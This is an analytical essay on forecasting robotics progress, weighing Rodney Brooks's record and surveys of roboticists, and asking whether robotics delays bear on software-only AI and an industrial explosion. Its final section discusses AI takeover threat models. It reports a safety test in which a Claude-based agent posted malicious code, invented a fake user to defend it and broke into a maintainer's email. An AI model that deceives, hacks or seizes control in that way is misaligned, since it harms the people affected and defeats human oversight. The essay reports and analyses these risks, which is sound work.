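| Brooks | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Always "not yet" | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Always 50 percent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Brooks's own rulings give him a nearly perfect score because he is strict about taxis and lenient about deep learning. A judge who applied the same standard to every prediction would score him only slightly better than someone who gave every prediction a 50 percent chance. If a lenient judge also accepted four-legged robots as a demonstration of home navigation, Brooks's score would worsen to 0.31.

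The confidence assumed for Brooks matters little, since at 70 percent instead of 90 he would score 0.19 with either judge. The choice of entries matters more, because these eight include the most disputed ones and so make him look worse than the full list would. Ten more NET entries in which nothing happened would improve his score from 0.21 to about 0.10, but they would improve the score for "not yet" just as much.

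Brooks and the "not yet" forecaster make identical predictions on the five entries about taxis and robots, so any judge would give them the same score. We therefore can't tell from his record on robots whether Brooks knew more than "not yet." But "not yet" was still useful advice in 2018. Someone who gave each of those five milestones a 90 percent chance of arriving before Brooks's date would have scored 0.81 on them with the strict judge and 0.49 with the lenient one.

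### The predictions for 2026 to 2035

Brooks, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, added a new set in 2025:

- Quantum computers: The successful ones will directly imitate physical systems, for specialized problems in materials and physics, instead of running general computations.
- Self-driving cars: Waymo and, after it, Amazon's Zoox will determine whether they succeed in the US, and the key measure will be how often people have to intervene.
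- Humanoid robots: Beyond 2036, the dexterity of robots in regular use will still be "pathetic" next to that of people. Walking humanoids will also be too dangerous to stand near, unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical systems.
- Neural computation: Researchers will explore artificial neurons much more complex than today's, which date from about 1960, but no clear winner will emerge by 2036.
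- Language models: Models that can explain which data led to their answers will be key, and companies will compete over the mechanisms that keep models boxed in.

These are harder to score than the 2018 list, because people can argue about words such as "successful," "key" and "pathetic." Brooks can be much more precise. After Elon Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2020, Brooks and the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed to eat every one that was on the road on December 31 of that year. Anyone could check the number, which was zero.

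An outsider could score the humanoid prediction if Brooks split it in two and rewrote it along these lines:

- Dexterity: On December 31, 2035, no humanoid on general sale will be able to pass the following test. An independent laboratory picks 20 tasks at random from a published list of 100 and runs 50 attempts at each, in homes and workplaces that are new to the robot. Nobody teleoperates it. To pass, it must succeed in more than half of the 1,000 attempts, each within three times the time a typical adult needs. Probability: 90 percent.
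- Safety: By the same date, no US or European safety body will have certified a walking humanoid of 50 kilograms or more to work within a meter of the public without a barrier. Probability: 80 percent.

The probabilities and thresholds are only examples. The tasks should include ones that Brooks says humanoids have not demonstrated, such as grasping objects they can't see and handling several small objects in one hand. Physical Intelligence's robots would fail this test because they are too slow. A robot could improve a great deal and still fail, as Brooks thinks may happen. He could also give probabilities for several pass marks, such as 20, 50 and 80 percent, to show how much progress he expects.

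The new wording also corrects the date, since Brooks wrote "beyond 2036" but says his predictions cover only the years through 2035. It drops the condition about new types of mechanical systems because, with that condition, he could explain away almost any safe humanoid by pointing to something new in its legs.

### Deployment dates and research surprises

When Brooks has been wrong about deployment, he has usually expected it too soon. His forecast for electric cars offended some people, who thought it far too pessimistic, but sales have fallen well short of it. SpaceX had said it would land cargo on Mars by 2022. Brooks doubled the time the company had allowed and predicted no earlier than 2026, which was still too early. In his 2021 review, he refused to let other forecasters use Covid as an excuse. He argued that something unexpected nearly always gets in the way, so forecasters should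 allow for delays without knowing what will cause them.

Waymo is one exception if scored leniently, and SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket is a clearer one. The Falcon 9 flew 46 times in its first eight years and had flown 582 times by January 2026, which Brooks calls phenomenal growth that he did not foresee. This growth fits his rule that technologies already in use can spread faster, because the rocket was flying and landing reliably by the end of 2017. A dependable general-purpose robot might also spread quickly once someone had built one.

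His judgment of new research has been much worse. In January 2021, he agreed with a comparison of GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to a Ouija board, and wrote that "there is really nothing there." He also wrote that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, did not advance AI at all. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. When a reader asked in 2019 which papers would lead to the next big thing, Brooks replied that nobody could predict which line of research would succeed, which would also mean that nobody can confidently rule one out.

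The humanoid prediction depends on both kinds of judgment. If a breakthrough in robot hands came in 2031, companies would have less than five years to turn it into robots customers could buy, and Brooks would probably still be right. A breakthrough in 2027 would be much more likely to prove him wrong, and his record suggests he might not recognize it when it came.

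## Why roboticists disagree and whose judgment to trust

Rodney Brooks is the best-known skeptic in robotics, but surveys give little evidence that roboticists as a group expect AI to arrive later than other AI researchers do. Roboticists disagree among themselves, and their experience helps them more with some forecasts than with others.

### What the surveys found

In early 2017, Walsh asked three groups when computers would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person (*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, 2017). The table shows each group's median dates for three levels of probability, and how many of 70 listed occupations each group thought automation would put at risk within two decades.

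| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Occupations at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 roboticists | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 | 29.0 |
| 200 AI researchers | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 | 31.1 |
| 548 readers of a news article about AI | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 | 36.5 |

The roboticists gave a slightly later date than the AI researchers for a 50 percent chance, but a slightly earlier one for a 10 percent chance. They also gave 2.1 fewer occupations, a difference that was not statistically significant. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4.6 fewer to 0.4 more, so the roboticists may have been a little more cautious. Both groups of experts were far more cautious than the readers.

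The survey is nearly ten years old, so its respondents had not seen ChatGPT or most of the recent progress in learned manipulation. Walsh recruited the roboticists from authors at a leading conference and fellows of a professional society, who tend to be senior. The question also covered all kinds of work, so the two groups could have given similar answers even if they disagreed about physical work.

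Later surveys mostly leave out either roboticists or physical tasks. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published their results in October 2025, but the 2,778 researchers had answered in October 2023. They had all published at AI and machine learning venues, none of which specializes in robotics. They gave at least even odds that, within ten years, a leading lab could build robots to do each of these tasks:

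- Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing store employee.
- Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions.
- Beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometers of city streets, on two legs.

The researchers expected robots to take longer to wire a new house, but still to do it before AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics. AI solved such a problem first, with this year's proofs, so the researchers underestimated AI in mathematics. It is too early to say whether they also overestimated robots.

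The wording of a question can affect the answer more than the respondent's profession does. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when there would be a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer was in 17 years. They asked others how likely this was by certain fixed dates, and those answers implied 34 years. That 17-year difference is much larger than the four-year gap Walsh found between roboticists and AI researchers.

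The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts who assumed artificial general intelligence would come before 2100 gave a median date of 2050. The survey's definition covered only non-physical work, so the date is not a forecast about robots.

Skeptics who write essays may be more doubtful than the typical roboticist, since surveys within the robotics industry are more hopeful. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported a survey in which 53.7 percent of engineers thought that within five years robots would be able to adapt to new tasks and environments without constant human control. In Cathay Innovation's *Robotics & Physical AI 2026 Sentiment Survey* (2026), the median rating of optimism about the robotics market over the next five years was 5 out of 5, but Cathay is an investor, and its respondents included other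 investors and founders.

### Forecasts from inside the field

Individual forecasts about home robots and robot hands show the disagreement more clearly.

| Forecaster | Work | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Levine | Co-founder of Physical Intelligence | September 2025 | Robots that run households on their own by 2030, as a median estimate |
| Ken Goldberg | Berkeley professor and chief scientist of two robotics companies | August 2025 | No humanoid butlers or surgeons within a few years |
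| Pras Velagapudi | Chief technology officer of Agility Robotics | Late 2025 | Home butlers are out of reach for current systems |
| Benjie Holson | Roboticist at OpenAI | 2026 | Home robots are at least six years away |
| Rodney Brooks | Co-founder of Robust AI | 2025 | Deployed robots' dexterity will still be pathetic beyond 2036 |

Some of these forecasts are closer together than they look. Levine's date is a median, so he thinks there is about an even chance that such robots will arrive after 2030. Holson's six years is a minimum. If household robots arrived in 2033, Holson would be right and Levine would be only a little early.

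Levine and Goldberg also largely agree on how progress would happen. Levine told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expects a "self-improvement flywheel," in which robots get better by learning from their own work. Goldberg (2025), in *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, describes a similar "data flywheel," but thinks companies should start it with engineered robots that already earn money for their customers. They differ mainly on how soon a general-purpose robot will be good enough for customers to keep using it while it learns.

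The latest results leave room for both views. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the humanoid maker Figure reports that its robot completed 56 percent of whole tasks in 30 homes it had never seen. Figure ran the test itself, but it counted every attempt that needed a safety intervention as a failure. That result is impressive for unfamiliar homes, but a robot given five such tasks a day would complete all five only about one day in 18, assuming each had an independent 56 percent chance of success (0.56⁵ ≈ 5.5 percent).

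Several people who run robot companies also think the industry has overpromised. TechSpot reports that Kaan Dogrusoz, who leads the laundry-robot company Weave Robotics, called two-legged humanoids "the Newtons of our times," after Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s. The comparison implies that humanoids are a sound idea that has come too early, since smartphones later succeeded where the Newton failed. Nicolaus Radford, whose company Persona AI is developing a welding robot for shipbuilding, said that current robots were far from able to help in homes. Investors' advisers can be cautious too. Fortune (2026), covering a Bank of America forecast, calls the household humanoid "a 2040s story."

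### When experience makes a forecast reliable

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on when to trust it. The expert's environment must have regular patterns, and the expert must have had enough practice, with fast, clear feedback, to learn them. Experienced firefighters can often judge how a fire will behave because they have seen many fires and quickly found out whether they were right. People who make long-range political forecasts rarely get such practice. An expert's confidence is not good evidence that these conditions have been met.

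Roboticists meet them for some questions but not others.

| Question | Regular patterns | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Will this robot work at this site? | Many, such as oily parts slipping from suction cups | Days to months, over many installations |
| When will robots be able to do this task? | Some, such as how success rates rise with more data | Months to decades |
| When will someone invent a much better method? | Very few | Often decades |

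An engineer who has installed 60 robot arms is a good judge of whether the next one will work. But while they soon find out if a robot they approved fails, they may never learn that one they rejected would have worked. This could make experienced engineers too cautious, especially when a new kind of control policy can handle parts that the old ones couldn't.

For particular tasks, roboticists can get better feedback by publishing forecasts with short deadlines. Holson did this with his list of household tasks, and within months the results led him to revise his forecast for home robots. Most roboticists never write down such forecasts, so they can't easily learn from how they turn out.

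Nobody gets much practice at predicting breakthroughs. Brooks has a poor record of recognizing important new research, but optimists have no better way than he does to predict when the next breakthrough will come.

People can easily carry confidence from one question to another. In July 2026, Brooks wrote that real homes are hard for robots, and that he could say so "with conviction" because a company he co-founded had put 55 million cleaning robots in them. This experience is a good reason to trust him about clutter and narrow gaps between furniture, but a much weaker reason to trust his prediction of when robots will cope with them, because that also depends on research nobody has done yet.

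Roboticists' experience is therefore most useful for estimating how long it will take to turn a good demonstration into a dependable product, and less useful for estimating when that demonstration will happen.

### Who gains from each forecast

Brooks expects the useful robots of the future to have wheels, and his company Robust AI makes wheeled carts for warehouses. He also says that his robots, unlike Waymo's cars, "just work" without remote helpers. His company may benefit if customers share his doubts about humanoids. But Brooks may have chosen to build carts because he already believed that legs were impractical, in which case his business is evidence that he takes his forecast seriously.

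Other skeptics have interests too. Goldberg's data flywheel favors companies that already have robots at work, such as Ambi Robotics, where he is chief scientist. Cosima du Pasquier told Fortune (2025) that humanoids have "a very, very big hill to climb." She had founded a company a week earlier to give robots a sense of touch, so she could profit from helping to solve humanoids' problems.

Optimists usually have more money at stake. McKinsey counted about 50 companies that have each raised at least $100 million to develop humanoids, according to the same article. Fernholz reports that Figure alone has raised almost $2 billion since 2022. Venture capital funds typically aim to return their investors' money within about ten years, so a founder who expected to have a product in 2045 would struggle to get funding. Founders' public forecasts therefore tend to be early, even if every founder is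 honest, because founders who predict later dates are less likely to be funded. Jensen Huang also gains from optimism because Nvidia sells chips to robot companies.

Forecasts against a person's own interest deserve extra weight. Velagapudi says home butlers are out of reach, but this does little to hurt his humanoid company, Agility, because it sells its robots to warehouses and factories. Karol Hausman's statement that robot training data does not exist ready-made is better evidence, because his company's plans depend on overcoming that shortage.

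A conflict of interest doesn't show that a forecast is wrong, and skeptics can also be wrong about investment. State of AI predicted that investment in humanoids would decline as companies struggled to find customers. By its own count, investment instead rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025, though the doubts about customers may still prove right.

People also choose whether to work in robotics. Someone who expects home robots by 2030 has a good reason to join a robot company now, while someone who expects them in 2050 may prefer to work on software. A boom can therefore make roboticists more optimistic on average without anyone changing their mind. In November 2024, NextDraft's *Robotussin'* quoted an article that described an earlier "hopelessness" in robotics and said roboticists increasingly believed their field was approaching its ChatGPT moment. That change in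 mood is much better evidence of progress if the same people became more hopeful than if new people replaced them. Holson and Chris Paxton, at least, did change their minds.

Brooks is unusual because he deliberately looks for disagreement. In a 1997 film, which Fernholz quotes, he said he likes to find something that everyone implicitly assumes and "negate that thing." This can expose mistakes that others miss, but it also means he would probably have found something to reject in the humanoid boom even if most of its assumptions were sound.

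### How much a skeptic's warning should change a forecast

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a dependable laundry robot will go on sale within five years. A roboticist then says, "Not within five years." How much this should change the reader's mind depends on how often the roboticist says it in cases where the robot does arrive in time, and how often in cases where it doesn't:

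new odds of arrival = old odds × (how often they say it when the robot arrives / how often they say it when it does not)

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so a 50 percent chance is odds of 1 to 1. The rates below are invented.

| Skeptic | Says it when the robot does not arrive | Says it when the robot arrives | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
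| Always says it | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Usually says it | 95% | 70% | 42% |
| Says it selectively | 80% | 20% | 20% |

After a warning from the skeptic who usually gives one, the odds that the robot will arrive are 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74 to 1, which is a 42 percent chance. The warning should lower the reader's estimate by only 8 percentage points, even though this skeptic is right in 95 percent of the cases where the robot fails to arrive. A selective skeptic is right in fewer of those cases but gives a much more useful warning.

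An optimistic forecast from a habitual skeptic is very informative. If a skeptic who usually says "not within five years" instead says the robot will arrive within five years, the odds become 0.30 / 0.05, or 6 to 1, and the reader's estimate should rise to about 86 percent. Holson's change of mind was weaker evidence of the same kind, because his new minimum was still longer than five years.

The starting estimate matters as well. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 112 people gave a 74 percent chance that a general-purpose robot that learns new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*). If the same skeptics said "not before 2030," with the same rates, a reader who began at 74 percent should drop to 68 percent after hearing the skeptic who usually says so, and to 42 percent after hearing the selective one.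 A cheap robot that can learn some tasks could still be far from dependable, so 74 percent should not be anyone's starting estimate for a household robot that works alone.

The same warning from several skeptics is weaker evidence than it may seem, because roboticists read the same essays and struggle with the same hardware. If five skeptics who usually give this warning had reached their views independently, together they would lower a 50 percent estimate to about 18 percent. If all five are repeating one argument, the estimate should stay close to 42 percent, where a single skeptic's warning would leave it.

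In practice, almost nobody has recorded enough forecasts for readers to estimate these rates. Even Brooks's scored predictions about robots and driverless taxis match those of someone who always says "not yet," so readers can't tell from them how selective he is. Readers can learn more from his reasons, such as the lack of durable robot hands, because they can check whether those obstacles remain.

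The same calculation applies to optimists. Huang said in January 2025 that the ChatGPT moment for general robotics was "just around the corner," and in January 2026 that the one for physical AI was "nearly here," according to the Financial Times. If he would say something similar every January regardless of what robots could do, his predictions are no reason to expect that moment sooner.

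## Whether robotics experience bears on software-only AI

Robots and self-driving cars took much longer to reach customers than their early demonstrations suggested. That might be a reason to expect a similar delay for software-only AI. The argument has two premises:

1. Robots that impressed people in demonstrations took a long time to deploy.
2. The causes of the delay were general, so they affect any new kind of AI.

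One argument from robotics experience is that software-only AI will also come late. Brooks makes roughly this argument when he predicts slow deployment for language models as well as humanoids.

The history of driverless cars supports the first premise. The second premise is doubtful, because some of the causes are specific to machines that touch things. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and sidewalk delivery robots, drew a narrower lesson from them in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* He said practical barriers make physical work take much longer than software.

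The conclusion is also ambiguous, since AI could be slow to gain abilities or slow to change the economy once it has them. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) separates three claims that people who expect superintelligence soon tend to make together: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterward. The slow deployment of robots is mainly evidence against the third claim.

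### Which causes of delay carry over

| Cause of delay for robots | Does it affect software-only AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rare failures | Less, if a computer can check the work | The AI can try again, and a failed attempt does no harm |
| Scarce data | In some jobs | The web is full of code and mathematics, but a manager's decisions leave few usable records |
| Contact physics | No | Software doesn't touch anything |
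| Hardware | Weakly | Copying a program costs nothing, but running it takes chips and electricity |
| Installation | Usually less | The AI needs access to a firm's files and programs, but no gripper or fence |
| Organizational habit | Yes | People still have to change how they work |

The ability to retry a task quickly and without damage makes a big difference. If an AI solves a problem in only 10 percent of independent attempts and a computer can check its answers, it has a 99.5 percent chance of finding at least one solution in 50 attempts (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). A robot that carried eggs with the same success rate would break about 45 of them in 50 attempts. A robot that loads a dishwasher also has to succeed every evening, unlike an AI that needs to find a mathematical proof only once.

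This advantage disappears when software acts on the outside world. An AI agent that deletes a customer's records or pays the wrong supplier can't simply try again. A computer also can't quickly check whether legal advice was sound. In these jobs, software will have a long tail of rare failures, much like a robot's.

Habits can delay the adoption of any technology. Narayanan points out in *AI as Normal Technology* that electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories. But adoption can also be slow because the product isn't good enough yet. Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work, because today's models lack basic abilities to learn. If he is right, a better model could speed up adoption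 without any change in how firms behave.

### Proofs, code and released software

Mathematics is the clearest case of software-only AI arriving early. Binder notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that AI systems have begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems, and they have helped to settle dozens of well-known ones this year. A forecast for mathematics based on AI's delays in driving would have been badly wrong.

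Programming shows that deployment can be fast too. According to Binder, researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. GitHub launched Copilot, the first widely adopted coding assistant based on a language model, in June 2022, so the change took about four years, compared with the 20 or more that Brooks allows for software to spread. But AI companies make these tools themselves and are unusually eager to use them.

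The effect on finished software has been much smaller. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

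| Measure of output | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

So coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. The study explains this by the stages that people still do, such as reviewing changes and launching the product. It estimates how easily AI's output can make up for human effort at these stages, a quantity economists call the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 0 would mean that it can't do so at all, and the estimate is 0.25, which is low. If the two inputs also have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, the standard formula is

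output = (½ × AI's work⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

With an elasticity of 0.25, the exponent is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Multiplying AI's work by 2.8 raises output to 1.24, and even an unlimited amount of AI work would raise it to only 1.26.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased in any of the four. Either the extra apps are poor or people take time to find them, and the data can't show which.

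The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have helped more. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, so some may have done so just as a busy period began. The researchers tested for this in several ways, including by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. Any remaining bias from this timing would mean that the true effect on releases is smaller than the study's estimate.

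These results support the transfer argument for economic effects but not for abilities. Software has bottlenecks too, but they are people's time rather than worn gears and dropped parts, which could make them easier to remove. If AI learned to review and release software reliably, the human term in the formula would matter much less, and output could rise quickly.

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7 percent over ten years. As Erdil reconstructs the calculation, language models could affect 20 percent of tasks, measured by wages, and automation would pay for itself in 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Doing those tasks about 15 percent more cheaply adds a little under 1 percent to output. Erdil accepts this as an estimate for somewhat better versions of existing models, but objects that it leaves out any new abilities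 AI would gain. He mentions a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which omitted programming, mathematics and answering questions.

Roboticists' experience is a useful warning against assuming that a new ability will change the economy as soon as it appears, but it doesn't help much in predicting which abilities software will gain next.

### How the definition decides the answer

People usually define transformative AI as AI with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution. This definition leaves open whether the change has to involve robots, so people who forecast transformative AI may be forecasting very different things.

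| Milestone | Does it need robots? |
|---|---|
| AI does all the work of AI researchers | No, but it needs chips for experiments |
| AI does every job that people can do remotely | No |
| AI does medical research from start to finish | Yes, or people to do the laboratory work |
| AI does every job better and more cheaply than people | Yes |
| AI can keep itself running without people | Yes |

Slow progress in robotics should therefore push back forecasts for the last two milestones a lot, but barely affect those for the first two. This matters when reading surveys, because they define their milestones differently. Grace and colleagues asked about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, which would require capable robots, while the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) leaves out physical work.

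Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that research involves more physical work than it appears to. It lists 14 tasks that medical scientists do, such as preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials, and concludes that AI could do only six by abstract reasoning alone. Just one of those six is among the five most important tasks. The list is a fair objection to the idea that AI could soon replace whole laboratories, but an AI that planned experiments and left the samples to human technicians could still greatly speed up medical research.

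The essay's other objection is that research contributes less to the economy than people think. American labor productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022. Epoch AI estimates that research and development accounted for about 0.4 percentage points of that, or roughly 20 percent, and that around half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings. Even so, Epoch AI thinks fully automating research would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. That might be enough to count as transformative, though automating labor more broadly would add more.

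AI research is a special case because its experiments run on computers. If AI could do this research, each improvement might help it find the next one, and progress could accelerate without any robots. Epoch AI doubts that this would go far, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Nobody has measured how far extra thinking can make up for too few experiments. If the elasticity of substitution were about 0.7, as it is between labor and capital in American manufacturing, the formula above with equal weights would limit output to about five times its original level, however much thinking AI did. With an elasticity of 1 or more, there would be no limit.

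This bottleneck is physical, but it has little to do with robots' dexterity. People and specialized machines already make AI chips in large numbers and could keep doing so while AI did the research. Anyone who expects a chip shortage to slow AI research needs evidence about chip factories, which the history of humanoid robots doesn't provide.

### An industrial explosion

If AI could also do physical work, machines would build more machines, and the number of human workers would no longer limit how many factories are worth building. Production might then grow much faster than it ever has, which researchers call an industrial explosion.

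Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimated how quickly US industries could together build a second copy of themselves if robots did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it produced. He used US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment and buildings it uses. He estimated that the copy would take about one year, or well under two years with construction delays. If people consumed half of the output, the economy would double every 20 months.

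Today's economy has few of the necessary machines, so growth would start more slowly. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double for the first time and another two to double again. Robot production would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years.

His calculation is less sensitive to the quality of robots than a skeptic might expect. He found that making robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly change the growth rate. A robot that wore out ten times as fast would cost roughly ten times as much per year of work, so poor durability alone would not prevent an industrial explosion. Robots also wouldn't need humanlike hands, because a factory designed for them could mount tools directly on their arms. An industrial explosion could therefore be possible even if Brooks is right about robots' dexterity in 2036.

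Binder's weakest premise is that AI able to do people's cognitive work could also do nearly all the physical work. He argues that hardware is not the bottleneck, since people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. But those machines did slow, specialized jobs where sending a person was dangerous. They are evidence that robots can do some skilled work under good control, but not that they can run a whole economy. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is true only if the workers can move to the remaining tasks and those tasks are not all in one industry that supplies the rest. Binder also says current AI is not close to AGI and his own attempts to automate his job have failed.

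Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and that production had been doubling every six months. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears in a robot's joints. If humanoid makers bought the world's entire supply, they could make about 500,000 robots a year. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries.

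They then supposed that demand for robots surged at the end of 2027 because robots could by then do most manual work. The table shows how many humanoids they think the world could be making by the end of 2030.

| Humanoids per year | Judgment |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible, if makers of reducers expand aggressively |
| More than 15 million | Only if things go unusually well |

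Making a billion humanoids would take a century at a steady 10 million a year. If production started at 10 million a year and doubled annually, the total would pass a billion in the seventh year, so the long-run outcome depends far more on whether growth continues than on how many robots exist in 2030. Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build other robots, which could speed up production later. But the surge they imagine requires dependable general-purpose robots by the end of 2027, and current success rates make that unlikely.

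Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects a faster expansion. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* reports his view that superintelligent AI could create a robot economy in months by converting car factories. Denain and Rivière found that refitting an American car plant takes six to ten months, so that timeline is realistic for the first converted factories but not for a whole economy, which would also need the reducers.

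In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for production that doubles every week. In the three phases they describe, AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce themselves without people, and finally factories build things atom by atom. Weekly doubling would multiply output a millionfold in 20 weeks, so a shortage of raw materials would soon stop it. It also seems to depend on technology that nobody has built, whereas Binder's estimate uses production methods from 2017. The first phase is the most relevant to roboticists' doubts, because it could begin while robots were still bad at handling objects.

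### How software could speed up robots

Software-only AI could also speed up progress in robotics. AI researchers could design better learning methods for robots, build more realistic simulators, write control programs and suggest new designs for motors and sensors. A roboticist who extrapolates from the past 20 years assumes that people will continue to do most of this work.

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* finds that most of these possibilities still require physical tests. AI can test an improved chatbot entirely inside a computer, but an improved robot has to handle real objects. Better control also can't make a weak hand strong. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can carry 9 kilograms and the well-known Shadow hand only 4. Engineers are developing electronic skins and artificial muscles, and AI could help find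 suitable materials, but engineers would still have to make samples and see how well they survive a month of hard use.

Using more robots can shorten some of these tests but not others. By the 3/n rule, showing that a robot averages at least 1,000 hours between failures takes 3,000 hours of operation without a failure. A hundred robots could complete those hours in 30 hours, but a test that short would not reveal a cable that frays after six months. Engineers can speed up wear by running a robot hand faster or under heavier loads, though it might then fail differently than it would in normal use.

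A reader of the Inference Magazine essay replied that very capable AI would not need years of robotics research, because it could operate the robots itself. People learn to control an unfamiliar teleoperated robot within hours, the reader argued, and a superintelligent AI should be at least as good at it. Binder similarly argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, which is true by definition if those jobs include teleoperation.

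But AI may transform research long before it can do every remote job. GPT-6 Astra, for example, took about 40 seconds over each decision when it controlled a walking robot, a delay that would not matter in proving a theorem. Even an ideal operator would be limited by the robot's hands and sensors. So if AI became excellent at real-time control, robots would probably spread quickly in jobs that teleoperators can already do well, such as picking up and packing goods. Jobs that need stronger or more sensitive hands would take longer.

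### Whether an AI takeover needs robots

Some people think slow progress in robotics makes it unlikely that AI will soon take control from humanity. But Paul Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years," according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field 2026). Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human ratings and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

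Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that by a takeover Christiano meant that AI systems with goals of their own would make the important decisions on Earth, and people who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the chance of this at "something like a coin flip" within three years if AI development continues as fast as possible. In an interview in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within that year if developers do not slow down.

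None of this requires AI to have robot bodies. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Christiano as saying that his main short-term worry is the growing automation of AI development. According to Patel, Christiano also argues that people might have very little chance of controlling a system trained entirely inside a data center.

AI can already act on people through the internet. In his lecture, Christiano described a safety test in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub. When a person got in the way, the agent invented a user who argued that the code was reasonable, and it broke into a maintainer's email account. This is evidence that AI can deceive and hack without a body, though it falls far short of overpowering a government.

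In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) considers it unlikely that rogue AI will use military force to overthrow governments. He quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who disagrees. She thinks AI agents could first gain control of an AI company, at a time when governments and armies might fully depend on its systems. In her scenario, the AI would not have to build an army, because people would have connected it to theirs. This depends on what armies choose to automate, and they can automate drones and planning without having robots dexterous enough for housework.

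In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) accepts that superintelligence is possible but argues that the physical world would slow it down. He argues that moving enough material to build a machine civilization takes a long time, and that an AI could hardly prepare a worldwide attack unnoticed. He mainly disputes *AI 2027*, in which AI kills everyone in 2030 because people obstruct its plan to cover the land with factories and solar panels.

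Evidence about robots bears much more directly on a scenario in which AI kills everyone than on Christiano's, because that AI would need robots to run its power stations, repair its data centers and make new chips. In the Asterisk discussion, Cotra thought AI would probably be able to sustain itself without people within ten years, while Lee's median was 50 years and he gave it less than a 10 percent chance within 20. If Lee is right, an AI would need human workers to keep it running for decades. That would give people some leverage, since they could refuse to work, but it would not guarantee that they stayed in charge. An AI with enough money, influence or control over weapons might be able to make them continue.
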